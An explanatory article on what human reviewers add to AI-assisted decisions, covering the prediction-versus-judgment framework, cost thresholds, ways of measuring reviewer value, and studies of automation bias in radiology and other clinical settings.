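# What human reviewers contribute when AI models make the predictions

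## What does it mean for models to predict and people to judge?

In human review of AI-assisted decisions, a model produces an output about a case, and a person, the reviewer, sees that output and can accept or change the decision. Radiologists read scans alongside software that marks possible tumours. Loan officers look at a credit model's score before granting or refusing a loan, and judges in many American courts look at a risk score before deciding on bail. Social media moderators review posts that a classifier has flagged. Programmers approve or stop the steps proposed by AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks.

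A common defence of having people review AI predictions is that the model works out what is true or likely, and the person judges what matters. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) formalises this division of labour. The paper is about how cheaper prediction affects the value of human work, not about human review, but its definitions are exact enough to show what a reviewer would have to supply for the defence to hold.

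### Probabilities and payoffs

In their usage, a prediction is an estimate of an unknown fact from known information. The fact may be in the future, such as whether a borrower will repay, or in the present, such as whether a mass on a scan is malignant. Judgment, which they define much more narrowly than in ordinary speech, is the work of finding out how good or bad each possible outcome of a decision would be. A payoff is the positive or negative value of taking a given action when a given fact holds.

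A decision-maker who has both ingredients can choose by arithmetic. For each available action, multiply the payoff under each possible fact by the probability of that fact, and add up the products. The total is the action's expected payoff, and the best action is the one with the highest total. In symbols, with x for the action, θ for the unknown fact and s for the model's output:

choose the x that maximises Σ p(θ | s) · u(x, θ)

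where the sum runs over the possible facts. Prediction supplies p and judgment supplies u. Textbook decision theory takes u as given. Agrawal and colleagues ask how anyone comes to know it. Their answer is that a person has to work it out, at a cost in time and effort, for each pairing of an action with a fact, and they assume that this work is not itself a prediction problem.

The economists illustrate the point with a radiology report that gives a mass in a patient's liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Deciding whether to do a biopsy also requires six payoffs, one for a biopsy and one for doing nothing under each of the three possibilities. They leave open whether the radiologist or someone later in the chain of treatment should provide these payoffs.

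### One prediction, two right answers

Their other example, card fraud, shows why the size of a payoff matters as well as its sign. A bank must approve or block each transaction. If it knew for certain whether a transaction was fraudulent, it would need to know only that blocking fraud is better than approving it and that approving a legitimate purchase is better than blocking it. When the bank is unsure, it also has to know how much worse one mistake is than the other.

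Let p be the predicted probability of fraud, B the cost of a wrong block (an annoyed customer, a lost sale) and M the cost of a missed fraud. Count correct decisions as costing nothing. Blocking then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B, because it goes wrong only when the purchase is legitimate. Approving has an expected cost of p × M. Blocking is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to:

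p > B / (B + M)

The right-hand side is the threshold, the predicted probability above which blocking is worthwhile. Suppose two banks run the same model and get the same prediction, 0.15, for the same kind of transaction.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong block | 20 | 50 |
| Cost of a missed fraud | 180 | 150 |
| Threshold | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Expected cost of blocking at 0.15 | 17.00 | 42.50 |
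| Expected cost of approving at 0.15 | 27.00 | 22.50 |
| Cheaper action | Block | Approve |

Bank A should block the transaction and Bank B should approve it. Both have read the prediction correctly, and their decisions differ only because mistakes cost them different amounts. A better fraud model would not remove this difference in decisions unless it made the prediction nearly certain.

The threshold rule is older than the economists' model. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived it for machine learning and pointed out that a bank can rationally refuse a large transaction that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, refusing a fraud gains the bank 20 dollars, refusing a legitimate purchase loses it 20 dollars, approving a fraud loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate purchase earns 2% of the amount. The bank does better to refuse when the probability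 of fraud is above about 0.40 for a 10-dollar purchase, 0.15 for 100 dollars and 0.04 for 1,000 dollars.

The same rule applies in medicine. *Decision curve analysis revisited* sets the threshold for treating a patient by the ratio of the harm of treating someone healthy to the benefit of treating someone ill, and adds that this ratio is typically subjective and varies among clinicians and patients. Without such a ratio, a risk estimate can't guide a decision. As *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* notes, if a model puts a man's risk of prostate cancer at 40% and nobody can tell whether that is high, nobody can use the model to decide on a biopsy.

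### When better prediction makes judgment worth more

Prediction and judgment are two inputs to the same calculation. The economists' main result is that they are usually complements, meaning that improving one raises the value of improving the other.

An example with invented numbers shows how the value of prediction can depend on judgment. Two states of the world are equally likely. A safe action pays 6 in either state. A risky action pays 10 or 0 in each state, with even odds, and the decision-maker has to think the matter through to find out which. This thinking is the judgment. With neither prediction nor judgment, the decision-maker expects 5 from the risky action and so takes the safe 6. A perfect prediction alone changes nothing, because the decision-maker still does not know what the risky action pays in the predicted state. With judgment alone, the decision-maker takes the risky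 action only when it pays 10 in both states, which happens one time in four, and averages 7. With both, the decision-maker thinks only about the predicted state and takes the risky action half the time, for an average of 8, which is 1 more than with judgment alone.

That calculation assumes thinking is instant, but in the model of Agrawal and colleagues it takes time, and the delay reduces the payoff. If less than 75% of the payoff remains after the delay, the decision-maker in this example should take the safe payoff of 6 without thinking, and prediction again has no value. As judgment gets quicker, the value of prediction rises to about 1.17, when about 94% of the payoff remains. It then falls back to 1, because a person who judges almost instantly can think through both states beforehand and gains less from learning which one holds. Prediction and judgment are therefore complements over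 most of the range, but they become substitutes when judgment is very quick. When judgment is too slow to be worth doing, neither adds value to the other.

Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, illustrates the result with university admissions. A university can train an algorithm on past students to predict an applicant's grades. But it does not know how admitting people with high grades serves its long-run goals, such as its reputation and its finances. As the grade predictions improve, the university gains more from working that out.

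Better prediction affects the value of judgment differently when judgment means noticing things. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, model a person who may spot a hidden opportunity, which makes a risky action better than it looked, or a hidden cost, which makes it worse. For a lender, the safe action might be to refuse a loan. Without a useful prediction, the lender refuses by default, so a loan officer who notices a hidden weakness changes nothing, while one who notices a hidden strength may turn the refusal into a loan. Once a good model predicts that the borrower will repay, the lender grants the loan by default, and only noticing a hidden weakness can change the outcome. Better prediction therefore lowers the value of spotting opportunities and raises the value of spotting costs. For a person equally good at both, better prediction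 raises the overall value of judgment only if the risky action's possible loss, relative to the safe action, is more than twice its possible gain.

This loan officer contributes something closer to private information than to judgment in the narrow sense. Private information here means facts about a case that the reviewer has and the model's inputs leave out. Radiologists tend to call this contextual information, and lenders call it soft information. When "judgment" is used for both, the difference is easy to miss. It matters for human review because a person who is good at noticing facts may have no special standing to say what an outcome is worth.

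Both models also make the large assumption that people's conclusions are always correct, even though people may be slow or fail to notice something. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and mention the view that human judgment is so flawed that many decisions would improve with less of it.

### Decisions that people leave to the machine

A result in the same 2018 paper complicates the case for reviewers. The paper borrows a distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever's information determines the decision. A person has formal authority over many kinds of case and can choose which to monitor. Monitoring more kinds makes the person worse at spotting hidden costs in any one kind. In the cases that nobody monitors, the prediction alone determines the action, so the machine has real authority.

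Agrawal and colleagues prove that the best plan has a cut-off. The person monitors the kinds of case where spotting something matters most and leaves the rest to the machine. Surprisingly, the machine also handles cases just below the cut-off, where the person's skill, at its current level, would still have improved decisions. A fraud analyst might watch only large transfers and let small purchases go through on the prediction, even though the analyst could have caught some of the frauds among them. Watching the small purchases too would make the analyst worse at spotting fraud in the large transfers, and that loss would outweigh the gain. If high-value cases become more common, the analyst should watch an even narrower range of cases.

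In the model, this is a sensible use of scarce attention. It becomes a problem when an organisation chart shows a reviewer on every decision and someone assumes that every decision is actually reviewed. The analyst's name is on the small purchases too, and anyone who counts those as reviewed mistakes formal authority for real authority.

### From a theory of work to a case for reviewers

The economists' popular writing brought the split between prediction and judgment to a much wider audience. Digitopoly's *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016) forecast that as machines improved, human prediction skills would become less valuable and human judgment skills more valuable. Its example was a visit to the doctor, where the conversation about how the patient feels about risks and side effects counts as judgment. In *Rise of AI will raise importance of good human judgment*, Agrawal,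 Gans and Goldfarb (2017) described people who wait for a prediction and then assess the payoff, which is close to what a reviewer does. In their book *Prediction Machines*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) wrote that "Prediction machines don't provide judgment. Only humans do". In *From prediction to transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022) expected that the right to make decisions would move to wherever judgment is still needed. They sometimes hedged, as in a passage quoted in the University of Toronto's *AI advances to put greater value on human judgment*, which limits the claim to "many cases, especially in the near term".

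These are claims about which skills will be valuable and who should hold decision rights. The argument for human review takes a further step, from "people must supply the payoffs" to "a person should look at the model's output, case by case, before the decision takes effect". The step does not follow by itself. Bank A's managers exercised judgment when they settled on 20 and 180, and software can apply the resulting threshold to every transaction with nobody watching. For the reviewer to earn a place in the process, at least these things have to be true:

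- Reviewers examine the cases, closely enough that what they find could change the decision.
- They add something that the output lacks, which may be a better estimate of the facts or a payoff that the system has wrong or has left out.
- They form their payoffs independently of the model's output.

The last condition is the least obvious. Many systems give reviewers a recommended action, such as "block" or "release", when they could give a probability. A recommendation depends on a threshold, and the threshold depends on somebody's payoffs. Suppose Bank B buys software that Bank A tuned. For the transaction at 0.15, Bank B's analyst sees the word "block". If the analyst takes that word as a guide to how serious the case is, the analyst will sign off on a decision based on Bank A's costs instead of Bank B's. Goldfarb similarly says in an interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction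 Machines, O-Ring Tasks*, that an organisation that chooses a vendor delegates to that vendor its understanding of what matters, and should therefore know what it wants before it talks to vendors.

Showing people the probability helps, but it can also affect how they value the outcomes. Pauker and Kassirer's classic medical threshold model treats the probability of disease and the value of each outcome as independent. *The threshold model revisited* compares it with a version in which they are dependent. The second version applies to a doctor who dreads a missed cancer more as the percentage on the screen rises. That doctor counts the prediction twice, once as the probability of cancer and again in how bad missing it seems.

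### Four things a reviewer might add

People who argue for human review often use "human judgment" to mean several contributions at once. Each contribution needs different evidence and enters the calculation at a different point. The card transaction at 0.15 can illustrate all of them.

- *Catching errors.* The reviewer has the same data as the model and sees that the output is wrong. The "unusual" charge is a subscription that the customer has paid every March. This corrects p.
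- *Private information.* The customer phoned that morning to say that she was travelling, and the model's inputs do not include phone calls. This also corrects p, but no amount of care with the model's own data would have produced it.
- *Values.* The reviewer thinks that a wrong block would be worse, or less bad, than the bank's figures imply. The payment is to a hospital, say. This changes u, and it is the only one of the four that is judgment in the economists' sense.
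- *Accountability or acceptance.* A named person can explain the decision and answer for it, or the customer will put up with a refusal from a person that she would not take from software. This can have value even if the reviewer never changes a decision.

Accountability is the hardest of these to attribute specifically to the reviewer. Goldfarb argues in the Justified Posteriors interview that some person or group remains responsible however much judgment a model contains. But he is referring to the people who build the model and choose what to improve. It may make much less sense to hold a clerk at the end of the process accountable.

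A famous test of private information predates machine learning. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' informal predictions with those of simple statistical rules. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, revisits that work and what followed. A later review by Grove and colleagues covered 136 comparisons. Mechanical rules were clearly ahead in 46% of them and roughly level with the experts in 48%, and the experts were clearly ahead in fewer than 6%. Recht argues that the terms of the comparison almost guarantee this result, because the expert and the rule get the same data, there are few possible outcomes, and the score is an average over many cases. For people whose data are identical, one prediction gives the best average score, and a rule fitted to past cases will come close to it if the future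 resembles the past. An expert who makes different predictions for those people can only do worse on average.

Meehl's own example of an exception was the broken leg. An actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly lower the estimate to nearly zero. The example does not contradict the general finding, because the expert has a fact that the table lacks. Meehl still wanted a tally of how experts' predictions turned out, however they reached them, since a clinician who finds such exceptions too often will do worse than the table.

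The customer's phone call to Bank A is a milder example of a broken leg. Suppose such calls come four times as often before legitimate purchases as before fraudulent ones. The call then lowers the probability of fraud from 0.15 to about 0.04, which is below the bank's threshold of 0.10, so the analyst should approve the purchase. Approving it would be an override, meaning a final decision that departs from the model's recommendation. A colleague who didn't know about the call but weighed mistakes as Bank B does, with a threshold of 0.25, would also have approved the purchase. The log would show the same override in both cases, even though the analyst acted on new information about the purchase and the colleague acted on a different view of how bad each mistake is.

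Reviewers can also fail to add anything if they give the model's output too much or too little weight relative to their own evidence, which can happen even after a careful look at the case. Automation bias is giving the output too much weight, as when an analyst knows about the phone call but blocks the card anyway. Automation neglect is giving it too little, as when an analyst approves a transaction scored at 0.60 because the shop looks respectable. A general distrust of models is often called algorithm aversion.

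Rubber-stamping is approving the model's output without weighing it or examining it in a way that could have changed the decision. The cut-off result predicts behavior that looks just like rubber-stamping in people who are managing their attention well. Agreement alone does not prove rubber-stamping, because an analyst who accepts 99 of 100 recommendations may have read none of them, or may have read them all and found the model right 99 times.

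## How can one measure what a reviewer adds?

The easiest thing to count is how often reviewers override the model, but the override rate says little about whether they help. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right, and a reviewer overrides it 50 times. On a yes-or-no question, overriding a wrong answer always fixes it and overriding a right answer always spoils it, so:

right decisions after review = model's right answers + errors fixed − right answers spoiled

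| The 50 overrides | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Right decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well chosen | 30 | 20 | 910 |
| Random | 5 | 45 | 860 |

A reviewer who overrides 50 of the model's 1,000 answers at random fixes only about 5 errors, because a tenth of the answers are wrong. Depending on which answers the reviewer overrides, the number of correct decisions could be between 850 and 950. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example with a wider range. If a model is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their final accuracy can be between 33.3% and 100%.

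A reviewer can beat chance and still be less accurate than the model. In the example, chance gives 5 fixes in 50 overrides, but the reviewer needs more than 25 to improve on the model. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) counts fixed and spoiled answers in seven clinical studies, in which clinicians gave their own answer, saw the model's, and then made a final decision. Radiologists reading knee scans overrode the model 452 times, fixing 203 errors and spoiling 249 right answers. About 45% of their overrides were correct, compared with the 20% expected by chance, but they still lowered accuracy from the model's 80% to 77%. Endoscopists judging bowel lesions fixed 1,199 errors and spoiled 424 right answers, which raised accuracy from 73% to 80%. The radiologists overrode the model in 29% of cases and the endoscopists in 15%, so ranking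 the two groups by how often they overrode the model would wrongly put the radiologists first.

Recording people's first answers, as these studies did, also lets researchers measure reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the model's answer when their first answer was wrong and the model's is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the model's is wrong. Both are necessary, because a person who always switches scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Neither rate covers cases where the person and the model agree from the start, since those cases don't show whether the person relied on the model or on their own judgment.

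A simpler check is whether people accept right suggestions more often than wrong ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked separately at questions on which the model had low confidence. People adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, so they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones, but not well.

### Experiments with known answers

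The most direct experiment compares decisions made on the same cases by people alone, by the model alone, and by people who see the model's output. If people decide better with the output than without it, the model helps them. The argument for human review depends on whether people with the output decide better than the model alone.

Comparing results with and without reviewers measures the total gain but not its source. To measure error-catching separately, researchers can plant known errors in the model's output and count how many the reviewers find. They must also count how many correct outputs the reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. The results may not apply to ordinary work if the planted errors are easier to spot than the model's own, or so frequent that reviewers become more watchful than usual.

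Researchers can isolate the effect of private information by giving some reviewers, but not others, facts that the model lacks. A chest X-ray experiment described later does this with patients' histories. If decisions improve with the extra facts, the facts are informative and people can use them. If they don't, the facts may be uninformative, or people may be combining them badly with the model's prediction.

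### Outcomes that nobody sees

Unlike these experiments, records of real decisions show outcomes for only some cases. When a loan officer refuses a borrower whom the model would have accepted, nobody learns whether that borrower would have repaid. If the officer's 50 overrides are all refusals, the lender can't tell whether they fixed 30 errors or 5. This is the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues set out in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) explains that it also arises in bail courts, because when a judge demands cash bail, nobody sees what the defendant would have done if released on a signature.

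If we fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that refused borrowers would have repaid as often as accepted borrowers with the same score, we also assume that the officer knew nothing useful beyond the score, which is what we are trying to test. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that if the decision-maker may have seen unrecorded facts, the data can narrow an algorithm's performance only to a range. A single figure requires the assumption that, among cases with the same recorded facts, the missing outcomes are like the visible ones.

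Assigning cases to reviewers at random makes it possible to estimate some of the missing outcomes. Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 applicants at random. The lenient officer grants 900 loans, of which 90 default, and the strict officer grants 800, of which 50 default. Because the two groups of applicants are alike on average, we can estimate from the lenient officer's results that granting 100 more loans would have led to about 40 more defaults for the strict officer.

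The lender can also compare the strict officer with the model. It takes the lenient officer's 900 loans, whose outcomes it knows, and has the model reject the 100 that look riskiest. If more than 50 of the remaining 800 loans defaulted, the strict officer chose better than the model. This method, which Lakkaraju and colleagues call contraction, somewhat favors the model because the lenient officer has already removed 100 applicants, perhaps using private information. It also can't show whether those 100 would have repaid.

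### Information that the model lacks

A reviewer can be less accurate than a model and still have information that the model lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for this, which checks whether people's decisions help to predict outcomes after accounting for the model's inputs.

The test pairs cases with identical or nearly identical inputs. Suppose two patients look the same to the model, and a doctor admits one and sends the other home. If only one of them turns out to need hospital care, a doctor with no further information will have admitted the right one half the time, so swapping the two decisions should help as often as it hurts. The test randomly chooses whether to swap the decisions within each pair, repeats this many times, and checks how often the swapped decisions do as well as the real ones.

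They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The model was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score that uses nine patient characteristics. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have made them less accurate in 42 pairs and more accurate in 2. Swapping would have made no difference in the rest, because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. A result like this would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the doctors were using something that the score leaves out. This may include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about.

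The same doctors made the right decision to admit or discharge in 55% of cases, whereas admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right in 60%. The doctors admitted 99% of the patients who needed it, and the rule would have admitted 98%. Missing outcomes were a smaller problem than in lending, because the researchers could see whether discharged patients were readmitted within 30 days. The test does not rule out that a model could use the same information as the doctors. If a model were given the patient's list of medicines, its predictions might also reflect the blood thinners.

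Information also has to change a decision to have value. At Bank A, the travelling customer's phone call changes the decision from block to approve, which saves about 12 in expected cost. Bank B would have approved the purchase anyway, so the call has no value there.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, proved in general that the value of consulting a person equals the expected loss from sticking with the model's choice after learning what the person knows. They then estimated this value for five radiologists judging five conditions on 500 chest X-rays. When both kinds of error were weighted equally, consulting the radiologist had some value in all 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When a false alarm was weighted five times as heavily as a miss, it had none in 18 of the 25, although the radiologists knew as much as before. A test like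 that of Alur and colleagues can therefore find expertise in cases where review would not improve any decision.

### An ideal user of the same information

If a model is usually right and nothing about the case looks suspicious, following it is sensible, even if its answer proves wrong. Many studies nevertheless call it over-reliance whenever someone follows a model that turns out to be wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the model's recommendation. This decision-maker doesn't know the truth, but does know how often the person and the model are right in each kind of case.

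In an invented example of this comparison, the reviewer's first answer differs from the model's in 120 of the 1,000 cases. Of these 120, 40 are unusual and 80 are ordinary. The reviewer is right in 80% of the unusual cases and 30% of the ordinary ones.

| Who makes the final decision | Overrides | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 900 |
| Ideal user | 40 unusual | 924 |
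| Ideal user who must override 50 times | 40 unusual, 10 ordinary | 920 |
| Actual reviewer | 30 unusual, 20 ordinary | 910 |

The reviewer makes 10 of the 24 possible extra right decisions. Four of the missing 14 are lost because the reviewer overrides the model too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 10 are lost because the reviewer overrides it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Advice to trust the model more could recover at most the four. To recover the other 10, the reviewer would have to get better at recognising the unusual cases.

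They applied this method to earlier experiments. In one, people answered law school admission questions with a model's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the model too much. The re-analysis found that people did follow it too often, but that this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, had little chance of showing that people add anything, because the model was so much better than the participants that even ideal use of their answers would have added almost nothing.

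The same approach can put a value on the information in people's decisions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this for detecting faked videos. The model's predictions captured about 65% of the value that an ideal user could get from all the available information. People's decisions captured about 15% when they hadn't seen the predictions and only about 30% when they had.

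### What the experiments add up to

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that tested people alone, a model alone and the two together. The effect sizes express differences in performance in standard deviations, so that results from different tasks can be compared. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but 0.64 better than people alone (0.53 to 0.74). The comparison with people alone is the relevant one where the law requires a human decision. An organisation free to choose would, on average, have done better using only the more accurate of the two.

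The combination of human and AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27 when people chose among fixed options, as most reviewers do, but did better by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 effect sizes came from creative tasks, too few to show that this gain was real, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Whether people or the model did better alone mattered even more. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people alone beat the model, but fell short of the model by 0.54 where the model alone beat people. One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks, with a model that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the model, which was worse than the model alone. On identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues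 suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the model. The seven clinical studies fit this pattern, as the combination beat both the clinicians and the model in the three studies where clinicians alone beat the model, and in none of the other four.

Results varied widely between the experiments behind these averages, and the papers date from January 2020 to June 2023, before most research on generative AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis of generative AI experiments in which AI agents find the papers and extract the data. It covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. Combinations again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and the model alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The shortfall was calculated from only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes,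 because most of the experiments never tested the model alone. Without the outlying experiments, it is 0.20.

The participants in the earlier experiments may also have had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the first meta-analysis. Participants typically judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in the ten papers that gave feedback, but this evidence is tentative, and none of the experiments compared people who got feedback with people who did not. Reviewers who see thousands of cases and learn how they turned out might do better than the averages suggest.

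### Contributions that accuracy cannot show

Most of these measures score each decision against one correct answer, which can be misleading when some errors are more serious than others. In Alur and colleagues' data on emergency doctors, the most accurate rule was to admit only patients with a score above 7. It was right in 79% of cases, compared with 55% for the doctors. But it would have sent home 27% of the patients who went on to need urgent treatment, be readmitted or die, whereas the doctors sent home about 1%. Much of the doctors' apparent inaccuracy comes from their willingness to admit many patients unnecessarily to avoid missing a dangerous bleed.

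Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that weight errors by their cost. This weighting can change whether a reviewer appears to help or harm. Suppose the 50 well-chosen overrides all release transactions that Bank A's model had blocked. Fixing 30 wrong blocks saves 30 × 20 = 600, and letting through 20 frauds costs 20 × 180 = 3,600. The reviewer raises the number of right decisions from 900 to 910 but loses the bank a net 3,000.

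But someone has to choose the weights. Suppose the reviewer released some of those payments because they were going to hospitals, and she thinks the bank's figure of 20 badly understates the harm of blocking them. If the bank scores her by its own figures, it counts her disagreement as a mistake, and if it uses hers, it assumes she is right. The bank can learn from outcome data how many of the payments were fraudulent, but not how bad it would have been to block the legitimate ones.

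## Do reviewers notice when the model is wrong?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether experts notice planted errors. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that the researchers had chosen themselves but attributed to a fictitious new AI system.

Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. Categories 1 to 5 run from nothing notable to a strong suspicion of cancer, and 0 means the patient needs more tests. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence support system for breast cancer screening*, for example, counts 1 to 3 as benign and 4 and 5 as malignant. Doctors use the category when deciding what to do next, so a suggestion that is too low can lead to a missed cancer, and one that is too high to a needless biopsy.

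All the system's suggestions for the first 10 mammograms, a training set, were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied correct ratings out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 24.7 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 25.7 |
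| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28.5 |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. They still got most of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. The last column applies each group's percentages to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Someone who accepted every suggestion without looking would have scored 28. By this arithmetic, the very experienced radiologists did about as well as that person and the other two groups did worse, because all three groups also rejected nearly a fifth of the right suggestions.

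The scoring is strict, counting a radiologist as wrong for picking category 2 when the answer is 1, though neither category suggests cancer. The experiment also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without a suggestion. Some deference was reasonable, since the system had just been right ten times in a row. But the images contained evidence against the wrong suggestions, and the very experienced radiologists used it more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones.

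### Wrong marks and missing marks

People can make two kinds of error with an automated aid. They make an error of commission when they act on its wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when no warning sounds and a pilot overlooks a real fault.

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research. Mosier and Skitka introduced the term, and later work described people letting automated cues replace their own search for information (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, *Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026). In a 2010 review covering aviation, medicine and the military, Parasuraman and Manzey explained over-reliance as a problem of how people divide their attention, and found that people skip independent checks most often when they are mentally overloaded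 (summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, 2026).

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026), the newest mammography experiment, covers both kinds of error and uses a commercial tool's own mistakes. The researchers tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, judged them again with the tool, which marks suspicious regions and scores them from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included many of the tool's errors: 14 cancers that it missed and 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked.

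Of the cancers that the tool missed, the median reader found 71% without the tool and 39% with it. With the tool, readers also moved their eyes around these images slightly less, pausing on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers take this as a sign of reduced search effort. The change is small compared with the drop in cancers found, so some readers may have seen the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

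Readers did better with the tool even on the healthy cases it wrongly marked, correctly clearing a median of 39% of them, compared with 21% unaided. Experienced readers may be good at dismissing false marks, or the tool's scores may have reassured them about images that looked suspicious to people even without marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case in which the tool marked three regions with scores of only 35, 35 and 10. Six of the 10 readers wrongly marked something suspicious in that case without AI, and only two did with it. If the low scores explain the improvement, readers were following the tool's advice in these cases too.

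In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system read each mammogram first and a person read it second. The people missed 45 cancers in 1,760 readings, and the AI had also missed 32 of those. These shared mistakes alone do not prove errors of omission, because some cancers are faint enough for people and software to miss independently. Taib and colleagues' comparison with unaided readings is useful for this reason. The other 13 cancers were the opposite failure, in which the AI correctly flagged the cancer and the human reader dismissed the flag.

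### Does experience protect reviewers?

Experience seems to help most against false marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when false marks were present. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, an experiment on ear infections, wrong advice from an invented AI also misled medical students most and did not mislead doctors with at least 11 years' experience.

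Yet the screening readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment were experienced too, and they missed many more cancers when the tool did not mark them. A likely reason is that an expert can quickly check a spot the tool has marked, but to catch an omission they have to search the whole image as if the tool were not there, which is much of the work it could otherwise save.

Wrong advice about a matter of degree may also be hard to check, which could explain why even very experienced radiologists often followed the wrong categories suggested to them in Dratsch and colleagues' study. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, though those with more experience relied on it less. Time pressure made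 the errors larger when wrong advice overturned a good estimate, but it did not make this happen more often.

### Explanations can fail to expose a bad model

Seeing why a model reached its answer might help reviewers spot faulty reasoning even when the answer looks plausible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

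The participants judged two cases without AI, then six with a model's ratings. Some ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half of the participants also saw a heat map showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. For the biased models, these maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in the older patients. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another biased model, which linked heart failure to being overweight. Its heat map highlighted body fat.

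| Change from the unaided accuracy of 73%, in percentage points | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The map helped by 1.5 points with the accurate model and 2.2 points with the biased ones. The difference should have been much larger if the map exposed the bias. The Hospitalist reports that most of the damage was a loss of specificity, meaning that participants made more errors of commission, diagnosing diseases the patients did not have.

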